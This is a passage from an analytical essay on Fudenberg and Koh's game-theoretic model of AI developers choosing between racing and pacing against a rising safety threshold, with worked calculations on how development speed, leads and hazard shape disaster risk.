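The firms will not always start level and on the threshold, so a pacing strategy has to specify what they do everywhere else. For tied firms, Fudenberg and Koh's version works as follows:

- Below the threshold, both race up to it, since there is no danger in doing so.
- On the threshold, both pace.
- Up to a certain distance above the threshold, both stop until it catches up, and then pace.
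- Farther above the threshold, both race forever.

Firms give up on safety in the last case because they would have to wait too long for the threshold to catch up. If they are a distance D above it, the wait lasts D/g units of time, during which their profits do not grow and the hazard continues. In the example with an effective hazard of 0.9, tied firms wait if they are less than about 0.65 above the threshold (own calculation). At that distance, the wait would last 1.3 units of time. The same two firms, with the same willingness to pace, can therefore be perfectly safe or race to disaster depending on where they start.

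If one developer is ahead, the follower races until it catches up. This gives the leader a reason to slow down early, because the sooner the two are level, the sooner they can slow down together. If the follower moved more slowly, the leader would wait longer and gain less from waiting.

The leader chooses its best response to a racing follower. It can keep racing, or it can accommodate the follower by stopping if it is above the threshold and pacing if it is at the threshold. If the threshold reaches a stopped leader before the follower does, the leader paces until the follower catches up. If the follower gets there first, both wait for the threshold. In either case, they end up pacing together.

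When its lead is large, a leader can do better by racing than by accommodating its rival. In the example, a leader on the threshold would rather pace until its rival catches up than race forever only if the gap is smaller than about 0.29 (own calculation). A larger gap takes the rival longer to close, and meanwhile the leader's profit grows slowly and the rival's progress holds it back. Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold slows down however far ahead it is.

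Sometimes the leader does best by racing first and waiting later. Fudenberg and Koh show this with an example in which g is 0.9 and the hazard is 4.8 times the distance above the threshold. The effective hazard is then 0.2018, just over the upper cutoff of 0.2. A leader that starts slightly above the threshold races briefly while the follower races a constant distance behind. Then the leader stops, the follower catches up, and both wait for the threshold to reach them. They pace from then on.

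The leader benefits from delaying accommodation because the hazard is small near the threshold, so racing a little longer adds little danger and lets it keep its lead for longer. If the hazard is the same at every distance from the threshold, the leader accommodates either immediately or never. So even when firms end up cooperating, the leader may first knowingly increase the danger for a time.

### When threats can depend on history

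These are all Markov strategies. Firms that remember who broke a tacit agreement might cooperate more, so Fudenberg and Koh also allow strategies that depend on history and look for subgame perfect equilibria. All the results below assume that the firms start tied on the threshold.

In the simplest such strategy, both firms pace until either stops pacing, and then both race forever. This works if the threat is believable, meaning that racing forever must be an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh ensure this by assuming that the hazard rate never exceeds (1 − g)α, however far the frontier is above the threshold. Against a racing rival, a firm that lets its capability fall one unit short of what it could have been multiplies its profit by at most e^(−α). It also cuts its cumulative hazard by at most the highest hazard rate divided by 1 − g. Under the assumption, this reduction is at most α, so it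 cannot make up for the lost profit.

With the cap in place, the threat sustains permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing (Proposition 3). For the profit formula above, this condition gives the same lower cutoff as before, so memory of past conduct doesn't let firms pace at any hazard where they couldn't already pace without it. Below the cutoff, no punishment can deter a firm from breaking away, because it can secure R(0) whatever its rival does.

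Proposition 3 also covers other profit functions and firms that differ from each other. For pacing to be permanent, each firm must then do better by pacing than by racing at every capability level the pair will ever reach. One firm with unusually large gains from racing is enough to rule out permanent pacing. Permanent pacing is also ruled out if racing becomes the better choice at even one future capability level, perhaps because the leader there takes almost the whole market (own inference).

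Fudenberg and Koh show that below the cutoff, firms that discount the future enough cannot sustain anything safer than racing, even a slowdown short of full pacing (Theorem 2a). Each firm can secure R(0), so any equilibrium must give the pair at least 2R(0) in total. When the hazard is low, slowing down together wastes growth and reduces the total. The pair might still gain by letting one firm run ahead. With α = 2 and β = 1, two firms both at capability 1 earn 5.4 between them, while a firm at 1 and a rival at 0 earn 7.8 (own calculation). But the firm left behind would need its own turn in the lead later, and with enough discounting that turn is worth too little. Joint racing then gives the highest total available, so every equilibrium is a perpetual race.

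To count as "enough", the discount rate plus the effective hazard must exceed (α² + β²)/(α − β), which is 5 for these values of α and β. The paper's own illustrations use a discount rate of 3, and when g is 0.5 the theorem applies only if the effective hazard is below 0.5, so the total is below 3.5 (own calculation). In such cases the theorem does not establish whether the firms could find a partial slowdown that both would keep to.

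When firms are patient, taking turns can be an equilibrium, but an unsafe one. Proposition 2 assumes a constant hazard in the middle range, where both racing and pacing are Markov perfect equilibria, and that the discount rate plus the hazard is less than α. One firm races while the other waits, then they swap, and any departure from the schedule sets off a permanent race. During a firm's turn, its profit grows faster than discounting and the hazard reduce its expected value. Fudenberg and Koh prove that both firms can earn more this way than by pacing. But the frontier is above the safety threshold throughout the first turn, which lasts at least one unit of time in their construction. With a hazard of 0.6, the probability of a disaster within one unit of time is already 45 percent (own calculation). Better cooperation between the firms therefore does not guarantee more safety, because they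 cooperate to raise their profits and the more profitable arrangement here is riskier.

Theorem 2b limits the probability of disaster in equilibrium when the discount rate is above α and safety advances at more than half of top speed. If one firm pauses and leaves its rival in front, the rival controls the danger and can drop back to the threshold, so whatever it does instead must be worth at least as much to it. A disaster would end the rival's profits too, so the caution it exercises for its own sake also protects the firm that paused. This guarantees the pausing firm a payoff that can be higher than R(0), and repeating the argument with the firms' roles alternating can raise the guarantee further. An equilibrium with a very high probability of disaster would give the firms less than they are guaranteed, so none can exist.

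The result places an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date, but no lower bound. The upper bound is uninformative in the middle range of hazards, because perpetual racing is an equilibrium there and the highest possible risk is therefore the risk of a full race. The bound can be informative only at higher hazards, where the guaranteed payoff may exceed the payoff from racing.

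### How much depends on the assumptions

Having more than two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model would make pacing possible at lower hazards without making racing any less stable (own calculation). Suppose there are n firms, and progress by each rival reduces a firm's profit at the same rate β. Pacing together then lowers each firm's growth by (1 − g)(α − (n − 1)β), a loss that shrinks as n rises because more rivals are holding back. A leader who slows down alone still gives up (1 − g)α. The practical difficulty would be that more firms have to expect each other to slow down. By contrast, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide their resources between speed and safety, and find that above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though the expected value of success is negative.

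A follower is also harmless in this model. If a follower can cause a disaster, as in Stafford and colleagues' model, a leader that slows down may be waiting for the rival that is the main source of danger, and the frontier's height no longer measures the risk.

In the model, the only downside of developing at top speed is the risk, so the model exaggerates the temptation to race. In reality, capability research uses computing power that a company could sell. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI by moving computing power to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. In their made-up example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent of its computing power and raises the share serving customers from 19 to 51 percent. A company that slowed down like this would immediately earn some revenue in exchange. If racing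 takes a fifth of a firm's profit and slower development costs proportionally less, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to about 0.22 with the values used in the table, so the firms could pace at a hazard of 0.3 (own calculation).

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold rises at speed g without anyone devoting resources to it. In Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), by contrast, a lab has to take computing power for safety research from its customers or from capability research. If firms had to do this in Fudenberg and Koh's model, each would be tempted to leave the work to the other, because a higher threshold protects both. Safety would then advance more slowly, which Fudenberg and Koh show makes pacing harder to sustain. Safety research may also need access to more advanced systems, in which case holding the frontier back would slow the threshold's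 rise as well.

In practice, no one can measure where the safety threshold is. The firms in the model know its exact height and agree on it, so each can tell whether the other is pacing. If one real company thinks current safeguards can handle a more capable system and its rival disagrees, what the first considers pacing will look to the rival like the start of a race. Under a strategy of racing forever after any departure from pacing, that honest disagreement could set off a permanent race. The strategy that depends only on current positions is more forgiving because it calls for pacing again once the firms are level and the threshold has caught up (own inference).

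The assumption that r exceeds α − β limits which industries the model can describe. If both firms' profits doubled every year for as long as they raced, the discount rate would have to be above 69 percent a year (own calculation), and few companies discount the future so steeply. Such growth would have to be temporary, but the model cannot represent growth that fades because α and β are constant. The general version of Proposition 3 allows profits to level off, although the cutoffs in Theorem 1 would no longer apply as written.

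Finally, a disaster costs the firms in this model only their own future profits. Suppose each firm also faced a penalty equal to everything it could have earned by pacing from that point on, whether through legal liability or because its owners and staff would be among the victims. With a constant hazard, the hazard level above which pacing is worth more than racing would fall by half. In the top row of the table, the value of racing would fall from 0.435 to 0.383, below the 0.400 from pacing. With a penalty nine times as large as those lost earnings, the cutoff would be a tenth of its original level (own calculation). The harm to the public from a disaster could be far larger than any company's profits, so over a wide range of hazards the two firms would race while almost everyone else would want them to pace.

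## How the speed of progress changes the lowest disaster risk, from a tie and from a lead

The conditions for pacing in the previous section take as given how fast the safety threshold rises and how fast developers can advance. Better safety research would raise the threshold faster, and more chips would let developers advance faster. Fudenberg and Koh work out the effect of faster safety progress. They fix developers' top speed at 1, so finding the effect of faster capability progress requires a further calculation.

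### Faster safety, higher hazard and more patience

Both of their cutoffs contain the factor 1 − g, and dividing by it leaves a single ratio to watch:

effective hazard / (1 − g)

Pacing is an equilibrium when this ratio is at least α − β, and racing is an equilibrium when it is at most α. The ratio never falls when safety advances faster, the hazard rises, or firms become more patient (Proposition 1 of the paper). Each of these changes can therefore make pacing an equilibrium or stop racing from being one, but cannot do the reverse.

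Suppose the hazard is 0.3 at any distance above the threshold, with α = 2 and β = 1. If safety advances at half of top speed, the ratio is 0.6 and pacing is not an equilibrium. At 80 percent of top speed, the ratio is 1.5 and both pacing and racing are equilibria. At 90 percent, the ratio is 3 and racing is no longer an equilibrium (own calculation).

A higher hazard favours pacing because it makes a race worth less. Faster safety progress has two opposing effects. If the threshold rises faster, the distance between it and a racing frontier grows more slowly, so the race is safer and more tempting. But firms that pace also grow faster, so they give up less by not racing. Fudenberg and Koh show that the second effect is always at least as strong as the first. If the distance grows half as fast, the extra growth from racing halves exactly, but the hazard at each date falls by at most half,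 because each further unit of distance adds no more hazard than the one before. Firms are also more likely to survive into the later part of the race, where the hazard is highest, so that part counts for more in their decision.

Patience also affects the two cutoffs through those later dates, because a patient firm cares more about profits late in the race, when the frontier is farthest above the threshold. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, the late part of a race is no more dangerous than the early part, and patience has no effect on the cutoffs.

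If the hazard is constant, however small, racing stops being an equilibrium once safety is fast enough. But if the hazard is proportional to the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety is almost as fast as capability. With α = 2, β = 1 and a discount rate of 3, it does so whenever the hazard is at most four times the distance. If the hazard is at most twice the distance, pacing is not an equilibrium at any safety speed below top speed (own calculation). As the two speeds converge, the danger of a race and the extra growth from it shrink together, so their ratio stays below the level that would change the firms' behaviour.

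### Putting the top speed back

The results from here on are own calculations from Fudenberg and Koh's equations, except where the text attributes them to a paper.

Dividing every other rate by the top speed m restores m to the model and converts those rates to the paper's units. The safety speed becomes g/m, the discount rate r/m and the hazard λ/m. Theorem 1, which gives the cutoffs for pacing and racing, then applies as written.

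In the paper's units, a higher top speed therefore makes safety slower relative to capability and reduces the time at risk per unit of progress. By Proposition 1, both changes favour racing. But it also lowers the discount rate per unit of progress, which favours pacing. Proposition 1 alone is therefore not enough to determine whether faster capability makes pacing harder.

With a constant hazard λ0 above the threshold, it does settle it, because patience then has no effect on the cutoffs. Multiplying both conditions through by m gives:

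- Pacing is an equilibrium if m ≤ g + λ0/(α − β).
- Racing is an equilibrium if m ≥ g + λ0/α.

These are the earlier cutoffs with m − g in place of 1 − g, so they depend on the difference between m and g, not on the ratio. Suppose α − β is 1, λ0 is 0.3, the top speed m is 0.8 and the safety speed g is 0.5. Pacing is then just possible. If both speeds double, to 1.6 and 1.0, the difference grows from 0.3 to 0.6 and pacing is no longer an equilibrium. The safety speed would have to reach 1.3 to restore it. AI tools that sped up capability and safety research by the same factor would therefore make pacing harder in this case, provided they left the hazard per year unchanged.

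Few people would expect the hazard to be constant, since a system far beyond what safeguards can handle is presumably more dangerous than one slightly beyond it. The other hazards the model allows have no such simple formula. But it is still true that if permanent pacing from a tie on the threshold is impossible at one top speed, it is impossible at every higher top speed.

To see why, compare the two values as m rises. The value of pacing, P(0), does not depend on m at all, because firms that pace never use their top speed. The value of racing, R(0), adds up terms of the form

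e^(m(α − β)t − rt − H(t))

over all future dates t, where H(t) is the cumulative hazard of the race. The growth term rises in a straight line with m. The cumulative hazard rises with m too, but no faster than a straight line and possibly more slowly, because the hazard is a concave function of distance. The exponent as a whole is therefore convex in m, meaning that its graph is straight or bends upward. Taking the exponential and adding up over time both preserve this. R(0) starts at or below P(0) when m is barely above g, and a convex curve that starts at or below a flat line can rise through it only once.

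It may also never cross the line, or cross immediately. Suppose α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 5, and the hazard is proportional to the distance above the threshold. If the hazard is four times the distance, pacing fails at every top speed above 0.5. If it is six times the distance, firms can pace at any top speed up to about 2.7. Modestly different assumptions about how steeply the hazard rises can therefore change the highest top speed at which firms can pace by a factor of about five.

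### The minimum risk from a tie

With a constant hazard, the effect of speed is easy to follow across its whole range. In this example, α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 5 still hold, and the hazard is 0.3 at any distance above the threshold. If one unit of time is ten years, the hazard is 3 percent a year and the discount rate is 50 percent a year. The two firms start tied on the threshold.

| Top speed m | What the equilibria are | Minimum disaster risk |
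|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.50 | The frontier cannot pass the threshold | Zero |
| 0.50 to 0.65 | Pacing, but not racing | Zero |
| 0.65 to 0.80 | Both pacing and racing | Zero |
| 0.80 to 1.06 | Only racing | Disaster is eventually certain |
| Above 1.06 | Racing, and possibly others | Above zero, but unknown |

Between 0.65 and 0.80, the technology permits complete safety, but the firms may still race if each expects the other to. In numerical work on their own model, Stafford and colleagues similarly found that the minimum and maximum disaster risks differ most when the incentive to trade safety for performance is moderate.

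The minimum risk of disaster jumps at a top speed of 0.80. At 0.79, the firms can be perfectly safe. At 0.81, every subgame perfect equilibrium is a permanent race, with a 26 percent probability of disaster in the first ten years and 78 percent in the first fifty. At that speed, racing is worth 0.2227 to each firm per unit of starting profit flow and pacing is worth 0.2222. This advantage of about 0.2 percent is enough to rule out the safe outcome.

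The upper limit of 1.06 comes from Theorem 2a, which shows that when the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium for firms that discount the future enough. With the top speed restored, the discounting condition is that r + λ0 exceeds m(α² + β²)/(α − β), or 5m in this example. The example uses a discount rate of 5 so that the theorem covers some speeds above 0.80. With the rate of 3 that Fudenberg and Koh use in their illustrations, the condition would hold only at speeds below 0.66, where pacing is possible anyway. The cutoffs at 0.65 and 0.80 would not change.

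At top speeds above 1.06, racing is still an equilibrium, so the maximum risk is unchanged. Fudenberg and Koh's proof no longer rules out arrangements in which one firm runs ahead while the other waits, and some of these might be less dangerous than a full race. But none can be completely safe. If the frontier never rises above the threshold, two initially tied firms can together earn at most 2P(0) in this example. Each can secure R(0) by racing, which is more than P(0) at top speeds above 0.80, so at least one firm would abandon any completely safe path. How far above zero the minimum risk lies is an open question. Theorem 2b does not answer it, because it gives only an upper bound on the risk and, with these numbers, applies only to top speeds below 1.

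All of this assumes that m is below 5. At higher speeds, profits in a race without disasters would grow faster than firms discount them, and the model no longer applies.

### When one developer leads

Now suppose one firm is exactly on the threshold and its rival is a distance G behind. Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy with a constant hazard, the follower races to catch up, and the leader either waits for it immediately or races forever.

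Waiting means pacing on the threshold. The leader's profit grows at the rate αg from its own progress and shrinks at the rate βm because its rival is racing. The leader therefore discounts the waiting period at a net rate of

B = r − αg + βm

The gap closes at speed m − g, so the wait lasts T = G/(m − g). Waiting for that long and then pacing together is worth

(1 − e^(−BT))/B + e^(−BT) P(0)

per unit of the leader's starting profit flow. If the leader races instead, the gap never changes and it gets R(0), which is 1/(r + λ0 − m(α − β)). Setting the two equal gives the largest gap at which the leader waits:

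G* = ((m − g)/B) × ln[(P(0) − 1/B)/(R(0) − 1/B)]

The term 1/B is the value of pacing alone against a rival that never catches up. When the top speed is below 0.65, 1/B is greater than R(0), the formula does not apply, and the leader waits no matter how far ahead it is. At a top speed of 0.80, P(0) equals R(0) and the critical gap shrinks to zero.

The table gives the critical gap at three intermediate speeds, for a discount rate of 5 and for more patient firms with a rate of 1. The head start is the time a developer needs to cover the gap at top speed. The unit of time is again ten years, so the discount rates are 50 and 10 percent a year.

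| Top speed m | Critical gap, r = 5 | Head start | Critical gap, r = 1 | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.07 | 13 months | 0.56 | 8.5 years |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 5 months | 0.25 | 3.6 years |
| 0.75 | 0.01 | 2 months | 0.11 | 1.4 years |

A small increase in top speed sharply reduces the largest lead compatible with waiting, even though two tied firms could pace at all three speeds. The head starts above are not estimates for AI companies, because at 0.70 units a decade, two racing firms would only double their profits in ten years.

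A leader that waits is worse off until the follower catches up and better off afterwards. At a top speed of 0.70, the waiting leader gives up profit growth of 0.40 to avoid a hazard of 0.30, a net loss of 0.10 per unit of time. Once the firms are level and both pace, each gives up only 0.20 to avoid the same hazard, a net gain of 0.10. At a top speed of 0.66, the loss is only 0.02 and the later gain is 0.14. At 0.75, the loss is 0.20 and the gain is 0.05. Faster progress thus increases the loss from waiting and reduces the later gain. A larger gap prolongs the loss and delays the gain, which is why patience has such a large effect when one firm leads, although it has none on the cutoffs for tied firms.

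When both firms start below the threshold, they race up to it, and the leader arrives first with the same advantage in capability it started with. If that advantage is larger than the critical gap, the leader keeps going.

### A lead that stays the same

On these numbers, a lead looks more dangerous than a tie at speeds between 0.65 and 0.80. At a speed of 0.70 and a discount rate of 5, tied firms on the threshold can be perfectly safe, while a leader with a gap of 0.05 races, which makes disaster certain eventually. But the critical gap applies to one strategy, in which the follower always tries to catch up. The leader might be willing to slow down if the follower agreed to stay behind.

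Two firms could tacitly agree to advance at the safety speed, with the leader staying on the threshold and the gap never changing, and to race forever if either departs from this. Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 3 uses such a threat only for firms that start level, but the step in their proof showing that the threat is credible holds from any starting position. As long as the hazard is no higher than (m − g)α, a firm's best response to a rival that always races is to race too, whether it is ahead, behind or tied. In the example, this is true at any top speed of 0.65 or more.

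With the gap fixed, each firm's profit grows at the rate g(α − β), as in a tie. Each firm therefore gets P(0) per unit of its own starting profit flow if it keeps to the agreement. If it breaks the agreement, its rival races at once, the gap again stays fixed, and it gets at most R(0). The agreement holds whenever P(0) is at least R(0). This is true at any top speed up to 0.80, whatever the size of the gap.

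The payoffs for a top speed of 0.70, a discount rate of 5 and a gap of 0.05 show why the leader accepts this agreement but would not wait. Each payoff is per unit of the firm's own starting profit flow.

| Outcome | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.2174 | 0.2174 |
| Leader waits, then both pace | 0.2157 | 0.2361 |
| Both pace and the gap stays fixed | 0.2222 | 0.2222 |

The follower most wants the leader to wait, but the leader would rather race than wait. Both prefer the fixed gap to a race. The lowest disaster risk in any subgame perfect equilibrium is therefore zero at every top speed up to 0.80, from a lead as well as from a tie, provided the leader starts on the threshold. At top speeds below 0.65, the threat of racing is not credible, but the leader waits anyway.

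This makes safety possible, but real rivals may struggle to achieve it. In the example, the follower would have to accept a profit about 14 percent below the leader's forever, and both firms would have to agree on the size of the gap they are preserving. After a breach, they would also have to keep racing even when both could gain by returning to the agreement. Unlike the pact in *The IAEA Solution*, this one gives the follower nothing for staying behind except avoiding a race.

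In Fudenberg and Koh's game, allowing non-Markov equilibria removes the difference between a tie and a lead on the threshold at speeds up to 0.80. Stafford and colleagues leave the asymmetric and non-Markov equilibria of their game to future research. It is unknown whether allowing non-Markov equilibria would have the same effect there, since a follower in their game can cause a disaster itself.

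Stafford and colleagues discuss whether other countries should try to change the gap between two rival powers. In their model, helping either side could reduce the danger, since a follower gambles only when it is behind but still has a chance of catching up. They warn against relying on this and suggest that reducing hostility, or dissuading both sides from deployment, may work better. Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, helping the leader would be a mistake at speeds between 0.65 and 0.80, because the follower never gives up and a larger lead only makes the leader less willing to wait. If the firms could agree on a fixed gap, outside help to either one would not change the minimum risk.

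### Starting above the threshold

The zero minimum depends on starting at or below the threshold. Developers might already be above it when they begin to think about slowing down, perhaps because they overestimated their safeguards. In that case some risk is unavoidable. Even if both firms pause at once at a distance D above the threshold, the hazard continues for the D/g units of time that the threshold needs to catch up, so the cumulative hazard is at least

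λ0 × D/g

With D = 0.5, g = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.3, the cumulative hazard is 0.3 and the probability of disaster is 26 percent. Any further advance of the frontier before the threshold arrives would raise both. The formula does not include the top speed or the gap between the firms.

Faster safety progress lowers this floor. If g doubled to 1, the probability would fall to 14 percent. Stopping earlier also lowers the floor, and does so more if the hazard rises with distance. If the hazard is proportional to D, the cumulative hazard during the pause is proportional to D², so halving the initial distance cuts the cumulative hazard to a quarter. The model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* has no such floor, because its risk ends as soon as every firm has stopped.

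Self-interested firms would not reach the lowest disaster risk of 26 percent in this example. From a distance of 0.5, a joint pause followed by pacing is worth 0.189 per unit of starting profit flow, while racing is worth 0.217 when the top speed is 0.70. Either firm can secure the racing value whatever its rival does, so no subgame perfect equilibrium includes the full pause. This holds at every top speed above 0.5, because racing is then worth at least 0.208.

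Under the pacing strategy, the largest distance at which tied firms pause falls from about 0.04 at a top speed of 0.55 to about 0.015 at 0.70, 0.007 at 0.75 and zero at 0.80. Faster developers also cover that distance sooner. If one unit of time is ten years, two tied firms that race past the threshold have about eight years before waiting stops being worthwhile at a top speed of 0.55, nine months at 0.70 and three months at 0.75. Lowering the discount rate from 5 to 1 extends the nine months at 0.70 to about six years.

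## Why very slow and very fast progress can give similar results

Very slow and very fast progress can give similar results in two unrelated ways. The gap between developers may make no difference at either extreme, or the probability of disaster in a race may be the same at both.

### When the gap makes no difference

In the constant-hazard example from the previous section, the gap affects a leader's decision only at top speeds between 0.65 and 0.80. The table compares two tied firms with a leader that is 0.05 ahead of its rival. The frontier starts on the safety threshold, and the firms follow Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy when it is an equilibrium and race otherwise. The discount rate is 5 and the unit of time is ten years (own calculation).

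| Top speed | Disaster risk over ten years, from a tie | Disaster risk over ten years, from a lead of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 0% | 26% |
| 0.90 | 26% | 26% |

At 0.60, pacing is worthwhile for the leader even if its rival never slows down, and at 0.90 it is not worthwhile even if both slow down immediately. 0.70 is the only value at which the leader's choice depends on how soon the rival catches up.

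The gap between the firms does not affect the outcome at a speed of 0.60, where they are safe, or at 0.90, where they are certain to meet disaster eventually. Helping the follower catch up would change nothing at either speed, but at 0.70 it could turn a race into permanent pacing. An agreement to keep the gap fixed would remove even that effect.

Stafford and colleagues' proof about ties and gaps also covers only low and high learning rates, but in their model the gap still matters at both extremes. Their numerical results suggest the same ranking at many rates in between, so the proof is probably limited to the extremes because those were the cases they could prove, not because very slow or very fast learning is special (own inference).

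### When a race is equally dangerous

Now suppose that two tied developers start on the threshold and race until they have raised capability by an amount A. This takes A/m units of time. Meanwhile the threshold rises by gA/m, so the frontier ends up A(m − g)/m above it, and its average distance along the way is half of that. If the hazard rate is κ times the distance, the cumulative hazard is κ times the average distance times the duration:

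H = κ × A(m − g)/(2m) × A/m = κA²(m − g)/(2m²)

This is zero when the top speed equals the safety speed, peaks when it is twice the safety speed, and then falls towards zero as the top speed grows (own calculation). The table gives an example with κ = 1, A = 2 and g = 0.5.

| Top speed | Duration of the race | Average distance above threshold | Cumulative hazard | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
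| 0.50 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.55 | 3.64 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 28% |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 63% |
| 5.50 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 28% |
| 50.00 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 4% |

When the rate of progress is 0.55, developers spend a long time slightly above the level that safety work can handle. At 5.5, they go ten times as far above it for a tenth of the time. The hazard is proportional to how far above that level they are, so the total risk is the same in both cases.

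Any two speeds give the same risk if their durations add up to the time safety needs to rise by A, which is 4 in this example. Risk peaks at a speed of 1, where the race takes half that time. At lower speeds, a faster race takes developers much further above the threshold without being much shorter. At higher speeds, the distance can grow only a little more, because the frontier cannot end up more than A above the threshold, but the duration keeps shrinking.

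Risk is highest at intermediate speeds only when races are compared over the same rise in capability. Over the same period, a faster race is always more dangerous. After 2 units of time, the risk is 10 percent at a speed of 0.55, 63 percent at 1 and over 99 percent at 5.5, but by then the fastest developers have gained 11 units of capability and the slowest only 1.1 (own calculation). Faster progress can therefore raise the risk of a disaster before 2030 while lowering the risk of a disaster before AI can do all research.

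Another reason risk rises gently on the left of the hump is that a small excess over the threshold is only slightly dangerous. If the hazard were 0.3 at any distance above the threshold, the risk of a race through 2 units of capability would jump from zero at a speed of 0.5 to about 70 percent just above 0.5, then fall steadily at higher speeds (own calculation). Very fast progress would still be fairly safe by this measure, but slow progress would be as safe only if safety kept up completely.

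The formula also assumes that the firms race. With the previous section's payoffs and discount rate of 5, they cannot sustain permanent pacing at any speed above 0.5 if κ is 1. If κ is 6, they can pace at any top speed up to about 2.7. The minimum risk is then zero throughout that range, including at a speed of 1, where a race would be most dangerous. A race at 2.7 through the same 2 units of capability would carry a 97 percent risk (own calculation). When the hazard rises steeply, pacing can therefore remove the left side and the top of the hump, so that risk jumps suddenly at the speed where pacing fails.

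### What spoils the resemblance

Fast progress does well in this calculation partly because the danger ends when developers reach A. Gan makes a similar assumption in his model of competing labs, where danger ends once AI surpasses human experts. One possible reason is that such an AI, if still under control, can help align its successors. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes the related argument that total risk would probably stop rising soon after the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, because either a catastrophe would have happened or the AI could prevent any others.

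If reaching A brings no such rescue, developers who stop there remain in danger until the threshold catches up. Adding the risk of that wait gives

H = κA²(m − g)/(2mg)

which rises with the top speed throughout (own calculation). At a speed of 5.5, the race itself contributes only 0.33 to the cumulative hazard, but the developers finish 1.8 units above the threshold and wait 3.6 units of time for safety to catch up. The wait contributes another 3.3. A very fast race is therefore relatively safe only if it ends somewhere safe.

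Transition risk weakens the case for speed in a different way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished it from state risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Gan explains in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that for AI, transition risk comes from training a stronger model with unknown properties. Slowing down doesn't remove any of these steps, but it adds state risk by spreading them over more months.

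Suppose each unit of capability carries a fixed transition hazard of 0.2. A rise of 2 units then adds 0.4 to the cumulative hazard at any speed, so the risk is at least 33 percent even at very low or very high speeds. Speeds of 0.55 and 5.5 still give the same risk, 52 percent. Developers could avoid part of the transition risk only by stopping before they reach A.

Large jumps in capability may also be more dangerous than small ones, since developers learn less along the way. Suppose developers release a new model every 0.01 units of time, whatever their speed, and each release adds a cumulative hazard of ten times the square of its jump in capability. Doubling the speed doubles each jump and quadruples its hazard but halves the number of jumps, so the total hazard of the transition doubles. The table shows the example above with each of these complications added separately (own calculation).

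| Top speed | Original example | Danger lasts until safety catches up | Fixed transition risk | Large jumps are riskier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 10% |
| 0.55 | 28% | 30% | 52% | 36% |
| 1.00 | 63% | 86% | 75% | 70% |
| 5.50 | 28% | 97% | 52% | 76% |
| 50.00 | 4% | 98% | 36% | Over 99% |

Speeds of 0.55 and 5.5 give similar results only if the transition risk is fixed. If larger jumps are riskier, the risk hardly changes between speeds of 1 and 3, because the shorter exposure offsets the larger jumps. Above 3, the risk rises.

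The transition risk need not be fixed, because safety research may make each step less dangerous, as it does in Gan's model. Suppose the transition hazard per unit of capability is half the frontier's distance above the threshold, instead of a constant 0.2. Slow developers then take safer steps. The risk is 34 percent at a speed of 0.55, 78 percent at 1 and 71 percent at 5.5, and at higher speeds it never falls below 63 percent (own calculation).

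Many race models cannot distinguish a hazard per year from a hazard per unit of capability. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, for instance, fixes the speed of progress at 1, which makes the two numerically equal. If progress became twice as fast, the total risk incurred in reaching a given capability would halve if the hazard were per year, but stay the same if it were per unit of capability (own inference).

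### When acceleration makes the world safer

The most developed argument that faster progress can reduce total risk comes from economics. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. They model one technology path for the whole world, with no competing developers. In their simplest version, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. The total risk of passing through a range of technology is then the sum, over every level in that range, of

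hazard rate at that level / speed of progress at that level

Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level of technology and so halves the cumulative hazard. This is true even if progress leads to more dangerous technology, as long as the world would have gone through those levels anyway. People living through an acceleration might see the yearly hazard rise faster and wrongly conclude that the acceleration was making them less safe, when it was shortening the dangerous period.

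Whether acceleration helps in the long run depends on how the hazard changes as technology advances. If the hazard eventually falls towards zero fast enough, the world can survive indefinitely, and acceleration makes that more likely. If the hazard never falls, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Catastrophe is also certain eventually if progress stops for good at a technology level with any hazard.

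*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI runs the world and does nothing to reduce existential risk, and faster growth raises the hazard. In one version, the hazard levels off above zero. By Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reasoning, catastrophe is then inevitable, and faster growth may only bring it forward. They note that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy when long-term survival is impossible.

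Their result also requires a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. In the racing formula, this means m and g rise by the same factor. Doubling the top speed from 1 to 2 and the safety speed from 0.5 to 1 cuts the disaster risk from 63 to 39 percent. Doubling only the top speed, from 0.55 to 1.1, raises the risk from 28 to 63 percent (own calculation). The hump appears because capability speeds up while safety does not.

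Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of an unbalanced acceleration. The hazard rate is the level of technology times a safety factor that falls with time as 1/(1 + t)², whatever happens to technology. If technology grows as (1 + t)^k and k is below 1, the cumulative hazard over all time is 1/(1 − k). The chance of survival is 14 percent when k is 0.5 and 0.7 percent when k is 0.8 (own calculation). It is zero when k is 1 or more, because technology then grows too fast for the safety factor to keep the cumulative hazard finite.

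They think society's response will usually make faster progress safer. In their main model, a planner can give up some consumption to reduce the hazard. A poor society gives up nothing, so the hazard rises with technology. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. Long-term survival is possible in this model only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough as people become richer.

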